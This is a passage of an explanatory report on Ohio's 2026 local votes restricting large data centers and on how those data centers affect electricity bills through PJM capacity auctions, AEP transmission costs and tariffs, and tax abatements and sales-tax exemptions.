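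| Monroe Township (Adams) | Zoning vote | Adopts zoning limits on large data centers | Majority | Rogelberg |
| Sprigg Township (Adams) | Zoning vote | Adopts zoning limits on large data centers | Majority | Rogelberg |
| Wilmington (Clinton) | Four referendums | Cancels four rezonings for a data center | About 80% on each | The VW Independent |
| Ashville (Pickaway) | Referendum | Cancels the village's deal with EdgeConneX | Majority | Rogelberg |
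| Perry (Lake) | Initiative | Requires financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | More than 87% | The VW Independent |

### What voters were deciding

News reports described several of these questions inaccurately. The VW Independent, which carried an *Ohio Capital Journal* story, wrote that Wilmington's leaders had asked voters to rezone the four parcels. But the city had already rezoned them for a proposed $6 billion data center, and a group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development petitioned to reverse the rezoning. According to Ballotpedia, the group filed 1,529 signatures on March 20 and needed 1,122.

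A referendum petition suspends an ordinance until the vote, so Wilmington's rezonings never took effect. The residents who wanted separate rules for how data centers operate say they will try again (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

Ashville residents voted only on whether to keep the council's resolution on the EdgeConneX deal, and they canceled it. They did not adopt a ban, and the village's ordinary rules still apply to the site. Rogelberg overstated the measure's scope in reporting that residents had voted to block "entirely" a campus already under construction.

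Monroe and Sprigg townships, where the Killen and Stuart power plants stood, voted instead on whether to adopt their first zoning plans. Under Ohio law, a township's first plan takes effect only if voters in the area outside any city or village approve it. Rogelberg said both plans were meant to protect farmland from large data centers. Trustees can later rezone a site for a data center, but residents can then try to force a referendum, as Wilmington residents did.

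Perry's measure allows data centers. A developer that accepts local tax incentives must back its promises of tax revenue with a bond, which The VW Independent compared to an insurance policy. If the revenue falls short, the village can claim on the bond. The measure also requires noise limits, according to Rogelberg. Rogelberg calls it a resolution, while The VW Independent calls it an initiative. It may well be both, since residents of an Ohio village can propose a resolution by petition.

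A yes vote restricted data centers in 16 of the 21 measures: the 13 bans and restrictions, the two zoning plans and Perry's guarantees. In the five referendums, a yes vote would have kept what the council had passed, so opponents of data centers had to vote no. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a national results tracker, separates these two kinds of measure to test whether people are choosing restrictions or simply voting no. In Ohio the restrictive side won on both kinds, so a habit of voting no on unfamiliar questions can't explain the results.

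### Eight, nine, ten or thirteen bans

Reports have given at least four different numbers of communities with bans, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest number, eight, covers charter amendments with a 25 MW limit. AIStockWire lists these in Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury and Trenton, but Trapnell says Granville and Piqua banned data centers outright. WHIO's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026) also reports that the Piqua vote prohibits "any data centers". Granville's amendment more likely has the 25 MW limit, because petitioners in neighboring Heath and Johnstown used the statewide campaign's limit. Piqua is harder to settle. WHIO is a local station, which favors its account, but reporters often leave out the threshold when they describe a 25 MW ban.

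Two sources each count nine communities, but not the same nine. The VW Independent counts those whose measures followed the text of the proposed statewide amendment, including Trenton. Its nine are probably AIStockWire's eight plus one of Hubbard, Upper Sandusky and Urbana. Trapnell names nine places with bans, but leaves out Trenton and Pataskala.

The ten communities in The Blade's headline, *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities*, are those with bans on the ballot. AIStockWire's and Trapnell's lists together name eleven places: the eight, plus Hubbard, Upper Sandusky and Urbana. The Blade's ten are most likely among those eleven. Gearino's account of the activists gives a separate count of "about ten" measures, which are the questions that people in the statewide campaign's network helped put on the ballot. That count is smaller than the number of measures that began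 as petitions, which also includes Wilmington's four referendums.

The count of 13 is the most complete because it adds Grove City and Monroeville and covers every measure that would, in Rogelberg's words, "ban or heavily restrict" data centers. Rogelberg also reported that at least 14 communities had passed bans or other restrictions, but he published that figure on election night, before Oregon's results were in. The Vindicator's December total of 23 communities with outright bans must include some bans adopted by councils or trustees, since only 13 communities voted on a ban or similar restriction in November.

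The ballot measures have no end date, so "moratorium" is a misleading name for them. Putting a repeal of a charter ban on the ballot takes either a new petition or a two-thirds vote of the council. Rogelberg's headline says that Ohio has 125 local moratoriums and that the ballot measures will add more. The VW Independent calls the proposed constitutional amendment a "moratorium" and also uses the word for the 12-month pause that Conserve Ohio wants from the legislature.

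### From 61 to 87 percent

Oregon, an industrial suburb of Toledo, had the closest result among the eight charter amendments, but the ban still won by more than 21 points. Granville, a village east of Columbus, had the widest margin. The Blade's *Oregon voters approve ban on mega data centers* (2026) described Oregon's measure as a ban on "mega" data centers, which is a fair summary of its 25 MW limit.

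Part of the gap may come from whether a data center had been proposed. Oregon's voters were deciding on a proposal from Vantage Data Centers, which the company dropped after the vote. In Granville nobody had proposed a data center, and the organizers called their measure largely symbolic, according to AIStockWire. A ban is easier to vote for when the town isn't giving up a specific offer of jobs or tax revenue. But that can't explain the whole gap, because voters in Trenton and Wilmington were also considering actual projects, and about 80 percent chose restrictions. Some Oregon residents may also be more comfortable with large industrial sites because the city already has oil refineries.

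The highest reported share of yes votes was in Perry, for one of the mildest measures. That makes sense because even voters who would welcome a data center may want a guarantee that it will pay what it promised.

Most of these communities had an active dispute over a project, and in many, residents had organized well enough to get a question on the ballot, so they weren't a random sample of Ohio. Even so, the local results resemble statewide opinion. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. The comparison is rough because a temporary ban is easier to support than a permanent one.

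Statewide turnout was a record, according to Kasler's (2026) *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. This matters because a small group of committed opponents could have decided a low-turnout local election. In Trenton, for example, only about 16 percent of registered voters voted in November 2025. A year later, the data center questions shared a ballot with races for governor and US Senate, which brought out many people who don't normally vote on city business. Some of them will have skipped the local questions, so the statewide figure overstates how many people voted on data centers.

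Voters who turned out for the Senate race had probably heard about data centers too. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won, made them central to the campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers."

### The campaigns and their money

Geniusz (2026) reported in *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* that signs from Protect Grove City, a group supporting the local measure, stood across from the site where the developer Headwaters wants to build at least six warehouses of servers. In Trenton, members of WATER celebrated the result with a cake, wearing white "Vote Yes" T-shirts.

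The best-documented opposition was the court fight over Trenton's petition, but that case was about how many signatures the petition needed. A group such as the Ohio Municipal League can object to a low threshold without having any view on data centers.

The day after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America released a "good actor pledge." Its members, including Compass, Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage, promised to operate transparently, invest in their communities and avoid straining local power and water systems. The Data Center Coalition did not answer the *Ohio Capital Journal*'s request for comment on the results, according to *The VW Independent*.

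Ohio lets companies spend money on ballot questions, but it is too early to compare what the two sides spent. The reports that cover the end of the campaign aren't due until December 11. Committees that campaign on a local question file their reports with the county elections board, so the records for the 18 communities are spread across 16 counties.

### The Piqua recall

In Piqua, a city north of Dayton, voters also recalled three of the city's five commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor. The three had approved a Meta data center in November 2025. The 21 measures include Piqua's charter ban but not the recall.

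The recall required a special election on the same day as the general election. Mercer County Outlook's *Miami County to hold Special Election for Piqua Ballot Issues* (2026) reported that voters would decide both whether to remove the commissioners and who might succeed them. Mobley (2026), in *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*, reported that people had to take an extra step to vote in it and lined up behind a separate check-in sign on election day. An extra step can discourage people who don't feel strongly, so it would have helped the recall's supporters if they were more motivated than its opponents. But voters "overwhelmingly" chose both the recall and the ban, according to Ali (2026) in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*.

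The recall came too late to prevent the commissioners' decision. Piqua had already signed development and utility agreements for the Meta project, and AIStockWire reported that it was unclear whether the new ban applies to the project. Piqua has another election in February 2027, and WHIO expects the argument over data centers to continue.

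## Do data centers raise electricity bills in Ohio?

Data centers have raised the cost of keeping enough power plants available for Ohio and neighboring states, and they will probably raise the cost of transmission too. Their effect on a household's bill is harder to estimate. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel reported that electricity supply prices rose by 10 to 35 percent for many Ohioans in June 2025, but it didn't estimate how much of the increase came from data centers.

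An electricity bill has three main parts. The supply charge pays for power plants and their fuel, the transmission charge pays for high-voltage lines, and the distribution charge pays for local poles and wires. Data centers can affect each charge differently, and the best evidence is about the supply charge.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, and Washington, D.C. Besides running a market for electricity itself, PJM pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand peaks. This promise is called capacity, and PJM buys it by auction:

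1. PJM forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead. The forecast includes data centers that don't exist yet.
2. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough.
3. The most expensive offer PJM accepts sets the price for all of them.
4. Utilities and electricity suppliers pay that price and pass it on to their customers.

Because of the third step, a new data center can raise the price everyone pays for capacity. Suppose customers need 100 units and the owner of the last plant needed to supply them asks for $100 a unit, for a total of $10,000. If a data center then needs five more units and the next plant's owner asks for $150 a unit, PJM pays $150 for all 105 units. The original customers now owe $15,000 for the same 100 units.

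PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates this effect by recalculating each auction without existing and forecast data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38 percent, to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). By that estimate, data centers made the auction about 62 percent more expensive than it would have been without them. Over the last four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost, or 46 percent, to data centers.

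The July auction was for the year starting in June 2028, so it hasn't affected bills yet. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for that year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. Households will pay less than this, because businesses and data centers also buy capacity. Power Magazine notes that the $16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers, since some utilities own power plants or have private contracts that shield them from the auction price.

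The monitor attributed 9 percent of PJM's total wholesale costs to data centers, a much smaller share than for capacity costs alone. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported that the total had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion so far in 2026. It includes the electricity itself, so a large share of capacity costs can be a small share of the whole. Nine percent of the total is about $5.1 billion, while the increase over the year before was about $18 billion. If the 9 percent covers everything data centers added, most of the increase had other causes.

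A price cap has also held down costs. According to Utility Dive, PJM agreed to the cap with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and the monitor estimated that it saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions. The cap was due to expire before the July 2026 auction, but PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) includes a simulation "Without Cap and Floor," which suggests that PJM kept it. The monitor's estimates for data centers would have been higher without a cap.

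There is little sign so far that high prices are attracting new power plants, which are supposed to bring prices down eventually. For now, customers are mostly paying existing plants more. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared the July auction, although PJM's forecast of peak demand had grown by about 2,000 MW since the previous one. That earlier auction left PJM 6,517 MW short of the amount it needs for reliability. PJM blamed a surge in data center demand and global supply-chain problems.

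Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and offers clients the rebuilt model, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. SemiAnalysis and the monitor could both be right, because the monitor estimated what capacity would have cost without data centers, while SemiAnalysis estimated what it would have cost with a better model. When supply is tight, either removing data center demand or correcting the model can save billions, but the savings overlap, so they can't be added together.

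Bowring also wants PJM to change its rules. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. The monitor proposes that data centers contract for their own power plants, or that PJM buy their capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then no longer pay for plants built for data centers that never open.

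PJM has proposed a narrower version, a "backstop" auction to cover the shortfall. It acknowledged that the plan's success depends on states protecting their own retail customers from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to postpone its next regular auction, planned for December, until it removes data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

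### Who pays for new transmission lines

A data center usually pays for some equipment that serves it alone, such as a line from the nearest substation, but the costs of larger upgrades go into a shared pool. The *Joint Post-Hearing Brief* (2025), which Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power filed with state regulators, explains how this works in much of Ohio. Buckeye Power supplies rural electric cooperatives, and American Municipal Power supplies towns that run their own utilities. Both rely on the transmission system of American Electric Power (AEP), whose subsidiary AEP Ohio serves the Columbus area.

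AEP plans its lines to meet the demand in its signed contracts. It recovers the cost of each new line from everyone in its transmission zone, usually over 40 years or more. PJM divides the total due each year among AEP's own utilities, the cooperatives and the municipal systems according to how much power each used in the hour when the whole zone's demand was highest. Each then charges its customers for its share.

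In 2025 the total was about $2.9 billion and the zone's peak was 22,318 MW, or $130,204 per megawatt, up from $41,437 ten years earlier. Data centers didn't cause all of that increase, but AEP expects central Ohio's demand to grow from about 4,000 MW to 9,600 MW in a decade, mainly because of them. An AEP witness testified that another 4,500 MW of data centers would require three new lines of the highest voltage AEP uses. The estimated cost, based on similar growth in Virginia, is $10 billion.

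The cost of the lines remains even if the data center closes or is never built. A developer might go bankrupt, or request power at several sites and build at only one. A data center that does open might use less power than planned or install its own generators. In each case, other customers pay more for the lines. A large customer can also reduce its share of the cost by using less power during the one hour used to calculate that share. Amazon asked Ohio's regulators to bill its transmission costs on that basis, and Buckeye Power objected because AEP would still have to build the same lines.

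Federal rules don't settle who should pay. In July 2026, consumer advocates from five states complained that a federal order on large customers in PJM had left out the cost of network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### When large customers lower rates

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Most of the cost of a grid is fixed, so if a line has spare capacity, adding a customer leaves less for the others to pay. Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power said they support data centers in Ohio for this reason, as long as the data centers use the power they ask for and stay long enough to pay for what AEP builds.

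National data from recent years fit this argument. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compares price changes across the states and examines possible causes, including natural gas prices, storms, wildfires and renewable energy. Between 2019 and 2024, prices fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose in states where use shrank. According to the American Public Power Association, this link was one of the most stable results in the regression, a method that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant.

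This kind of study can't show that the growth caused the lower prices. Large customers look for cheap electricity, so low prices could have caused some of the growth. The average price also includes what large customers pay. Because they usually pay less per unit than households, adding more of them lowers a state's average even if no household's rate changes.

The researchers don't expect the pattern to hold everywhere. New supply was fairly cheap in those years, and *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a set of conference slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, warns that "the past may not be a prelude," with PJM as the example. Wiser (2025) likewise says in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* that the effect "could go either way."

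AEP's transmission figures show how data centers on the same grid can raise or lower other customers' bills. AEP had proposed a little over $1 billion of upgrades for its first 5,000 MW or so of data centers in central Ohio. If a new line costs customers about 10 percent of its purchase price each year, a round number for illustration, those upgrades would cost about $20,000 a year per megawatt. If the data centers pay the going rate of $130,204 per megawatt, they lower everyone else's costs.

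However, the first data centers also used up nearly all the spare capacity on central Ohio's power lines. Building lines for another 4,500 MW of data centers would cost $10 billion, which works out to about $222,000 a year per megawatt, well above the current rate. The rate for everyone in the zone would rise by about 12 percent if all the new data centers connected, and by about 34 percent if AEP built the lines and none did.

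Older evidence that growth in electricity demand lowers prices is a poor guide to what Ohio households will pay over the next few years. That effect depended on cheap new supply and spare capacity on the power lines, and central Ohio now lacks both.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 to study how it would serve the 30,000 MW they were expected to need, according to a client alert from the law firm Vorys. That is about as much power as the whole state uses at its peak. In May 2024 the utility asked regulators for a tariff, a set of prices and contract terms, that would apply only to data centers.

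Two groups then proposed rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a Meta affiliate and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group supported one. AEP Ohio, the Consumers' Counsel, Walmart and the regulators' staff supported the other, which had stricter minimum payments. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) adopted the stricter settlement and ordered AEP Ohio to end its moratorium as soon as possible.

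The tariff applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more, the same size the proposed constitutional amendment would ban. The initial contract lasts eight years plus a start-up period of up to four years. Throughout the contract, the customer pays for most of the power capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use it.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets a lower minimum for smaller sites than the 85 percent that news reports and the Consumers' Counsel usually give. A customer with more than 75 MW under contract pays for at least 57.5 MW plus all its contracted capacity above 75 MW, up to a limit of 85 percent of the total. The 85 percent minimum therefore applies only to contracts of about 117 MW or more. At 25 MW, the minimum is about 60 percent.

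Take a data center that reserves 100 MW, chooses the slowest start-up schedule AEP allows, and never uses more than 40 MW:

| Year of contract | Reserved capacity | Minimum | Billed when using 40 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 40 MW |
| 2 | 65 MW | 49 MW | 49 MW |
| 3 | 80 MW | 62.5 MW | 62.5 MW |
| 4 | 90 MW | 72.5 MW | 72.5 MW |
| 5–12 | 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5 MW |

From the fifth year on, the company pays for 42.5 MW that it doesn't use. At AEP's 2025 transmission rate, that comes to about $5.5 million a year, which other customers would otherwise have to cover. Under AEP Ohio's ordinary rate for large customers, which has a 60 percent minimum, the same data center would have paid for 60 MW. The company could leave after the ninth year, but it would owe another three years of minimum charges, through year 12.

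Most companies must also put up collateral worth half of their total minimum charges, unless they have a strong credit rating and enough cash. If a company cancels before service begins, or delays by more than a year, it must repay what AEP Ohio spent on the connection.

The tariff has three gaps. It doesn't address PJM's capacity prices, because the minimum covers the use of AEP's wires, not the cost of power plants. It doesn't cover other utilities' customers, such as the possible 1,300 MW site in Adams County, which would get its power from AES Ohio. It also exempted data centers that already had contracts when it took effect. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* later reported that AEP Ohio had 17,861 MW of data centers under contract, and that more than two-thirds of that (12,219 MW) predated the tariff.

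State regulators have since added two protections. In April 2026 they approved a minimum monthly charge for AEP Ohio's new data center customers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). The same case allowed the utility to collect $11 million more for distribution, compared with the $97 million it had requested. The second protection concerns default supply, the electricity a utility buys for customers who haven't chosen another supplier. A large data center that suddenly returned to default supply could raise the price for everyone else, so in August PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to buy power for such a data center separately and charge it the whole cost.

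Data center companies have offered a small amount of direct help with bills. Five of them agreed to provide $8.4 million for AEP Ohio customers, enough for about 21,000 people (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*).

### The manufacturers' appeal

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which represents some of the state's largest electricity users, opposes the tariff even though it applies only to data centers. The association fears that utilities will single out factories next. After regulators refused to reconsider their decision, it appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. In *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025), the association argues that the tariff unfairly discriminates against large users.

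The Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff on March 24, 2026, the Scioto Post reported. In early April, Hall (2026), who writes about agricultural law at Ohio State University, noted that the briefs were complete and the parties were waiting for an oral argument date. No ruling had been reported by early December, and the tariff remains in force.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also complains more broadly that utilities plan badly and then ask customers to pay for it. Its *Large Load Tariffs Cannot Fix a Bad Forecast* (2026) quotes the association's energy engineer, John Seryak, as saying that AEP used the 30,000 MW figure to create urgency and that it didn't reflect what the system needed. The association's *PUCO Begins Data Center Tariff Hearings* (2024) had already accused AEP of seeking a multibillion-dollar line "of dubious need."

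Once AEP Ohio required long contracts and collateral, companies signed up for only 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the 30,000 MW they had originally requested. This supports the manufacturers' view of the forecast. AEP presents the same drop as proof that the tariff works. Marc Reitter, AEP Ohio's president, told the Highland County Press that accurate estimates from data centers give the utility "the clarity to plan." The two views are compatible, since the original requests were inflated and having to pay for unused capacity made companies more realistic.

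AEP would not necessarily have built lines for all 30,000 MW. Its witness testified that the five-year forecast AEP uses to get transmission projects approved counts only signed contracts. But the demand under contract is still more than four times what central Ohio was using when AEP made its forecast.

The manufacturers' expert made a stronger claim, that the tariff itself could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). This could plausibly happen because utilities earn a return on what they build, and guaranteed payments from data centers make it easier to justify building more. But without the guarantees, other customers would bear more of the risk of whatever AEP did build. The association's criticism is a good argument for checking AEP's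 forecasts more carefully, but a weaker one for removing the minimum payments.

### Would a local ban lower anyone's bill?

A single community's ban will have almost no effect on what its residents pay for supply. PJM bought 145,777 MW of capacity at auction for the year starting in June 2027. The 250 MW data center in Trenton equals less than 0.2 percent of that, and the possible Adams County site would be under 1 percent. The auction price was also at its cap, with PJM thousands of megawatts short, so removing either project would probably not have changed the price.

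The developer may also build somewhere else. If a project moves from Ohio to Pennsylvania, PJM needs just as much capacity as before, and Ohioans still pay the higher price. They also still share the transmission costs if the project moves within AEP's zone, which extends into several neighboring states. Ohioans save more if the project leaves the zone before AEP builds lines for it. If it leaves afterward, other customers may have to cover part of the cost.

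Many bans together could have more influence, because capacity prices depend on PJM's demand forecast. If enough communities turn data centers away and developers cancel projects instead of moving them, PJM should expect less demand and buy less capacity. In July, before the Ohio votes, the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that local opposition was making future data center growth less certain. But this could help with bills only if PJM lowered its forecast before an auction and the rejected data centers stayed out of the whole 13-state region.

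## What do data centers bring to the places that host them, and what do they cost?

Electricity costs spread across a whole grid, so a town that turns a data center away may still pay for one built nearby. New Albany officials use this to argue for hosting. On the city's *Resident Questions* page, they say that if its data center companies had built elsewhere in central Ohio, residents might have shared the utility costs without getting the tax revenue.

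A host community can benefit from a data center, but how much depends largely on the deal it negotiates. The state government is in a weaker position because the cost of its sales-tax exemption has grown much faster than its forecasters predicted.

### Investment and jobs

Levy (2026) reported in *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* that companies invested roughly $37 billion in Ohio data centers and related projects in 2024 and 2025, and that Governor Mike DeWine considers it worthwhile. Cooper (2026) told lawmakers in *JobsOhio Testimony* that Amazon plans to invest $23 billion in the state by 2030. JobsOhio, the private nonprofit that leads the state's business recruitment, gave Amazon an incentive for its first Ohio data center about a decade ago. Cooper said Amazon has since exceeded its original hiring and payroll commitments about fivefold and supports around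 1,000 direct jobs.

Most of the work comes during construction. For the Meta project in Piqua, the City of Piqua's *Piqua I-75 Exit 78 Business and Industrial Park* (2025), a slide presentation, forecasts more than 1,000 workers on site at the peak and three to five years of building. Each construction job is temporary, but crews can move from one site to the next as long as companies keep building. Dorsey Hager leads the Columbus area's building trades council, whose members spend much of their time on data centers. He told Levy that developers might reconsider if the state stopped offering its tax break.

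Estimates of permanent jobs vary widely. University of Virginia researchers estimated about 4,500 in 2024, alongside 22,300 short-term jobs, according to WYSU's *Columbus will become second-largest data center hub in the Great Lakes region* (2026). A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce found 17,300 permanent jobs and 19,400 in construction, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers have claimed $2.5 billion in tax breaks since 2017*. *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), by the accounting firm PwC for the Data Center Coalition, estimated 24,120 direct jobs, using a broad definition that includes data center work inside other kinds of companies, such as IT services firms.

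The University of Virginia's number is closest to the number of jobs companies promise when they ask for tax breaks. Amazon pledged 1,058 jobs in Ohio, but other companies pledged an average of about 30 per facility, according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio committed at least 2.3 billion dollars in sales tax breaks*. João Ferreira, one of the Virginia researchers, told WYSU that a working data center might need one employee for an area the size of a Walmart.

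PwC's estimates also show that much of the growth comes from construction. Direct jobs in Ohio fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, from 24,450 to 24,120, while the jobs supported by capital spending rose from 26,880 to 42,980. PwC's total of 106,000 Ohio jobs also includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. PwC cautions that these are jobs the industry supports, "not activity newly created," so the total includes people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, such as an electrician who would have been wiring a hospital.

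Some of the supplier jobs are in places that badly need them. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, plans to add up to 730 jobs in Ohio, more than 500 of them in Ironton, on the Ohio River. Accelevation, near Dayton, has grown from 300 employees to more than 1,100. Cooper presented both as reasons to keep working with the industry. But these factories can sell to data centers anywhere, and Vertiv has customers in more than 130 countries. Ohio wouldn't necessarily lose its suppliers if it banned data centers.

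### What a town collects

A data center's most valuable contents are its computers, but Ohio no longer taxes most business equipment as property. Local property tax therefore falls on the land and buildings, and towns usually waive most of the tax on the buildings.

Local governments in Ohio give data centers property tax breaks through Community Reinvestment Areas, districts where state law lets them exempt new buildings from the tax. The exemption doesn't cover the land and can last up to 15 years, or 30 for projects the state designates as "mega-projects." According to Signal Ohio, data centers usually get a 75 percent exemption.

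Trenton's agreement with the developer Prologis shows how the money works. In July 2026 the council approved a 75 percent abatement for 15 years on the 250 MW project. WYSO's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) gives the finance director's calculation:

1. The four buildings have 220,000 square feet each. At $265 a square foot, they are worth about $233 million.
2. The abatement removes 75 percent of that, which leaves about $58 million to tax.
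3. Land brings the taxable total to almost $68 million.
4. The school district receives about $824,000 a year and the city about $513,000.
5. After the abatement ends, those amounts rise to about $3 million and $1.87 million.

If all four buildings open at once and tax rates don't change, the city and schools will collect about $20 million over the 15 years and give up about $53 million. Prologis also agreed to pay $1 million up front to the school district and a career center, and it has paid about $2.7 million for water and sewer service.

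The company expects to create 120 full-time jobs by the end of 2035, with a total payroll of about $9 million. It first offered a payroll of $5 million, which residents and city leaders considered too low. Each percentage point of city income tax on the $9 million payroll would bring in about $90,000 a year. The abatement works out to about $29,000 per job per year.

Whether Trenton is losing $53 million depends on what Prologis would have done without the abatement. At the council meeting, a resident asked why the city would give a tax break to a project whose main attraction was its tax revenue. Mayor Ryan Perry answered that the business wouldn't come otherwise, and that every business in Trenton has some kind of abatement. If he is right that Prologis wouldn't have come without the abatement, the city could not have collected the $53 million anyway.

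Some places may not need a tax abatement to attract a data center. In Wood County, south of Toledo, Meta had found open land, water, a substation and fiber-optic lines close together, and BG Independent News called the abatement "the cherry on the top." A town with a site like that has some bargaining power.

Other Ohio cities have waived the whole tax and negotiated fixed payments instead. The table compares Trenton's deal with Piqua's and with one that WHIO (2025) reported from Sidney, north of Dayton. The figure for Piqua's payment comes from *What is a CRA and TIF?*, an unsigned local website that quotes the city's agreement.

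| City and company | Abatement on buildings | Payments during the abatement | Permanent jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Prologis | 75% for 15 years | About $1.3 million a year to the city and schools | 120 | WYSO |
| Piqua, Meta | 100% for 15 years | $735,000 per building a year to the city in the first five years, plus payments to schools | 50 | City of Piqua; *What is a CRA and TIF?* |
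| Sidney, Amazon | 100% for 30 years | $50 million over 15 years, half of it for schools | 75 | WHIO |

The percentage of tax abated is a poor guide to what a town will receive. Sidney's abatement looks more generous than Trenton's, but payments to Sidney average about $3.3 million a year, more than twice what Trenton expects.

New Albany has probably gone furthest in protecting its revenue. The city sets a minimum annual payment for each data center, based on the payroll of an office or factory campus of similar size. If the company's taxes and fees fall short, it must pay the difference in cash to keep its tax abatement. According to the City of New Albany's *City Finances*, one hyperscale company generated as much revenue in 2024 as the city's 2 percent income tax would collect on $178 million in wages, or about $3.6 million. New Albany had an advantage in negotiating because so many companies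 wanted to be there, and a rural village dealing with its first developer may not get the same terms.

A data center can pay a rural school district more than a farm does, even with a large tax abatement. Commissioners in Scioto County, in southern Ohio, told a school superintendent that a planned data center would bring in far more money than the farmland did, according to Scioto County Daily News' *Packed commission meeting highlights debate over proposed data center tax abatement*. The company supplied that estimate, but it is plausible because Ohio taxes farmland at a low value.

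### Why the sales-tax exemption reached $1.57 billion

Data centers approved by the Ohio Tax Credit Authority are exempt from some or all of the state's 5.75 percent sales tax on construction materials and equipment, including servers and cooling systems. The exemption also covers gas power plants that a qualifying data center owns, Signal Akron reported.

In late 2024 the Ohio Department of Taxation predicted that the sales tax break for data centers would cost the state $135.8 million in 2025. It actually cost almost $1.57 billion, nearly 12 times as much, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Calls for change as Ohio sales tax break for data centers*. The forecast was for a fiscal year and the actual figure seems to be for a calendar year, but the six-month difference can't explain most of the gap.

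The forecasters relied on historical data, according to *Antonio calls for end to data center tax break*, a statement from the Ohio Senate's Democratic leader. Past spending didn't predict future spending well because the AI boom was just reaching Ohio. The exemption has no cap, so every additional $1 billion of fully exempt purchases costs the state $57.5 million. News 5 Cleveland calculated that companies claimed it on at least $27.2 billion of purchases in 2025. Companies also replace their servers every few years, and each replacement is exempt.

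Older contracts made the growth harder to control. Between 2014 and 2018, Amazon, Meta and Google signed agreements that give tax exemptions to all their data centers in Ohio, including any they add later. The exemptions last up to 40 years if a company invests $8 billion, and they require annual payrolls of only $1.5 million to $4 million. Most lawmakers had never heard of the agreements. Cleveland.com, which obtained the contracts, reported in *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026) that the three companies account for about three-quarters of the state's data center development.

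Each agreement could be worth at least $600 million. Signal Ohio spread that amount over 40 years, which is much more likely to be right than Cleveland.com's report that it was "annually." Both outlets appear to have described the same state document. The state probably calculated the figure by applying the sales tax rate to the minimum investment, because $600 million is 7.5 percent of the $8 billion minimum, close to the combined state and local sales tax rate in central Ohio. According to the document, the final cost could be "significantly higher," and the 2025 total suggests that it will be.

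Counties and transit agencies also lose sales tax, an estimated $166.8 million in 2024. The tax department hasn't released the local figure for 2025, but if local losses grew at the same rate as the state's, they came to about $470 million. That would bring the combined state and local loss to the $2 billion given in *Lame duck is an opportunity for legislators to act on data centers* (Bryden, 2026), from the left-leaning research group Policy Matters Ohio.

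### Does the state get its money back?

The Chamber of Commerce says data centers generate enough tax revenue to cover the cost of their sales-tax exemption. Its study attributes more than $1 billion in state and local tax to data centers in 2024, and PwC's estimate is similar. But only $260 million of the Chamber's total came directly from data centers, WOUB reported, and the University of Virginia's estimate is nearly the same, at $251 million. The exemption was worth about $722 million in state and local tax that year. Data centers cover that cost only if Ohio also counts taxes paid by their suppliers, their workers and the businesses those workers use.

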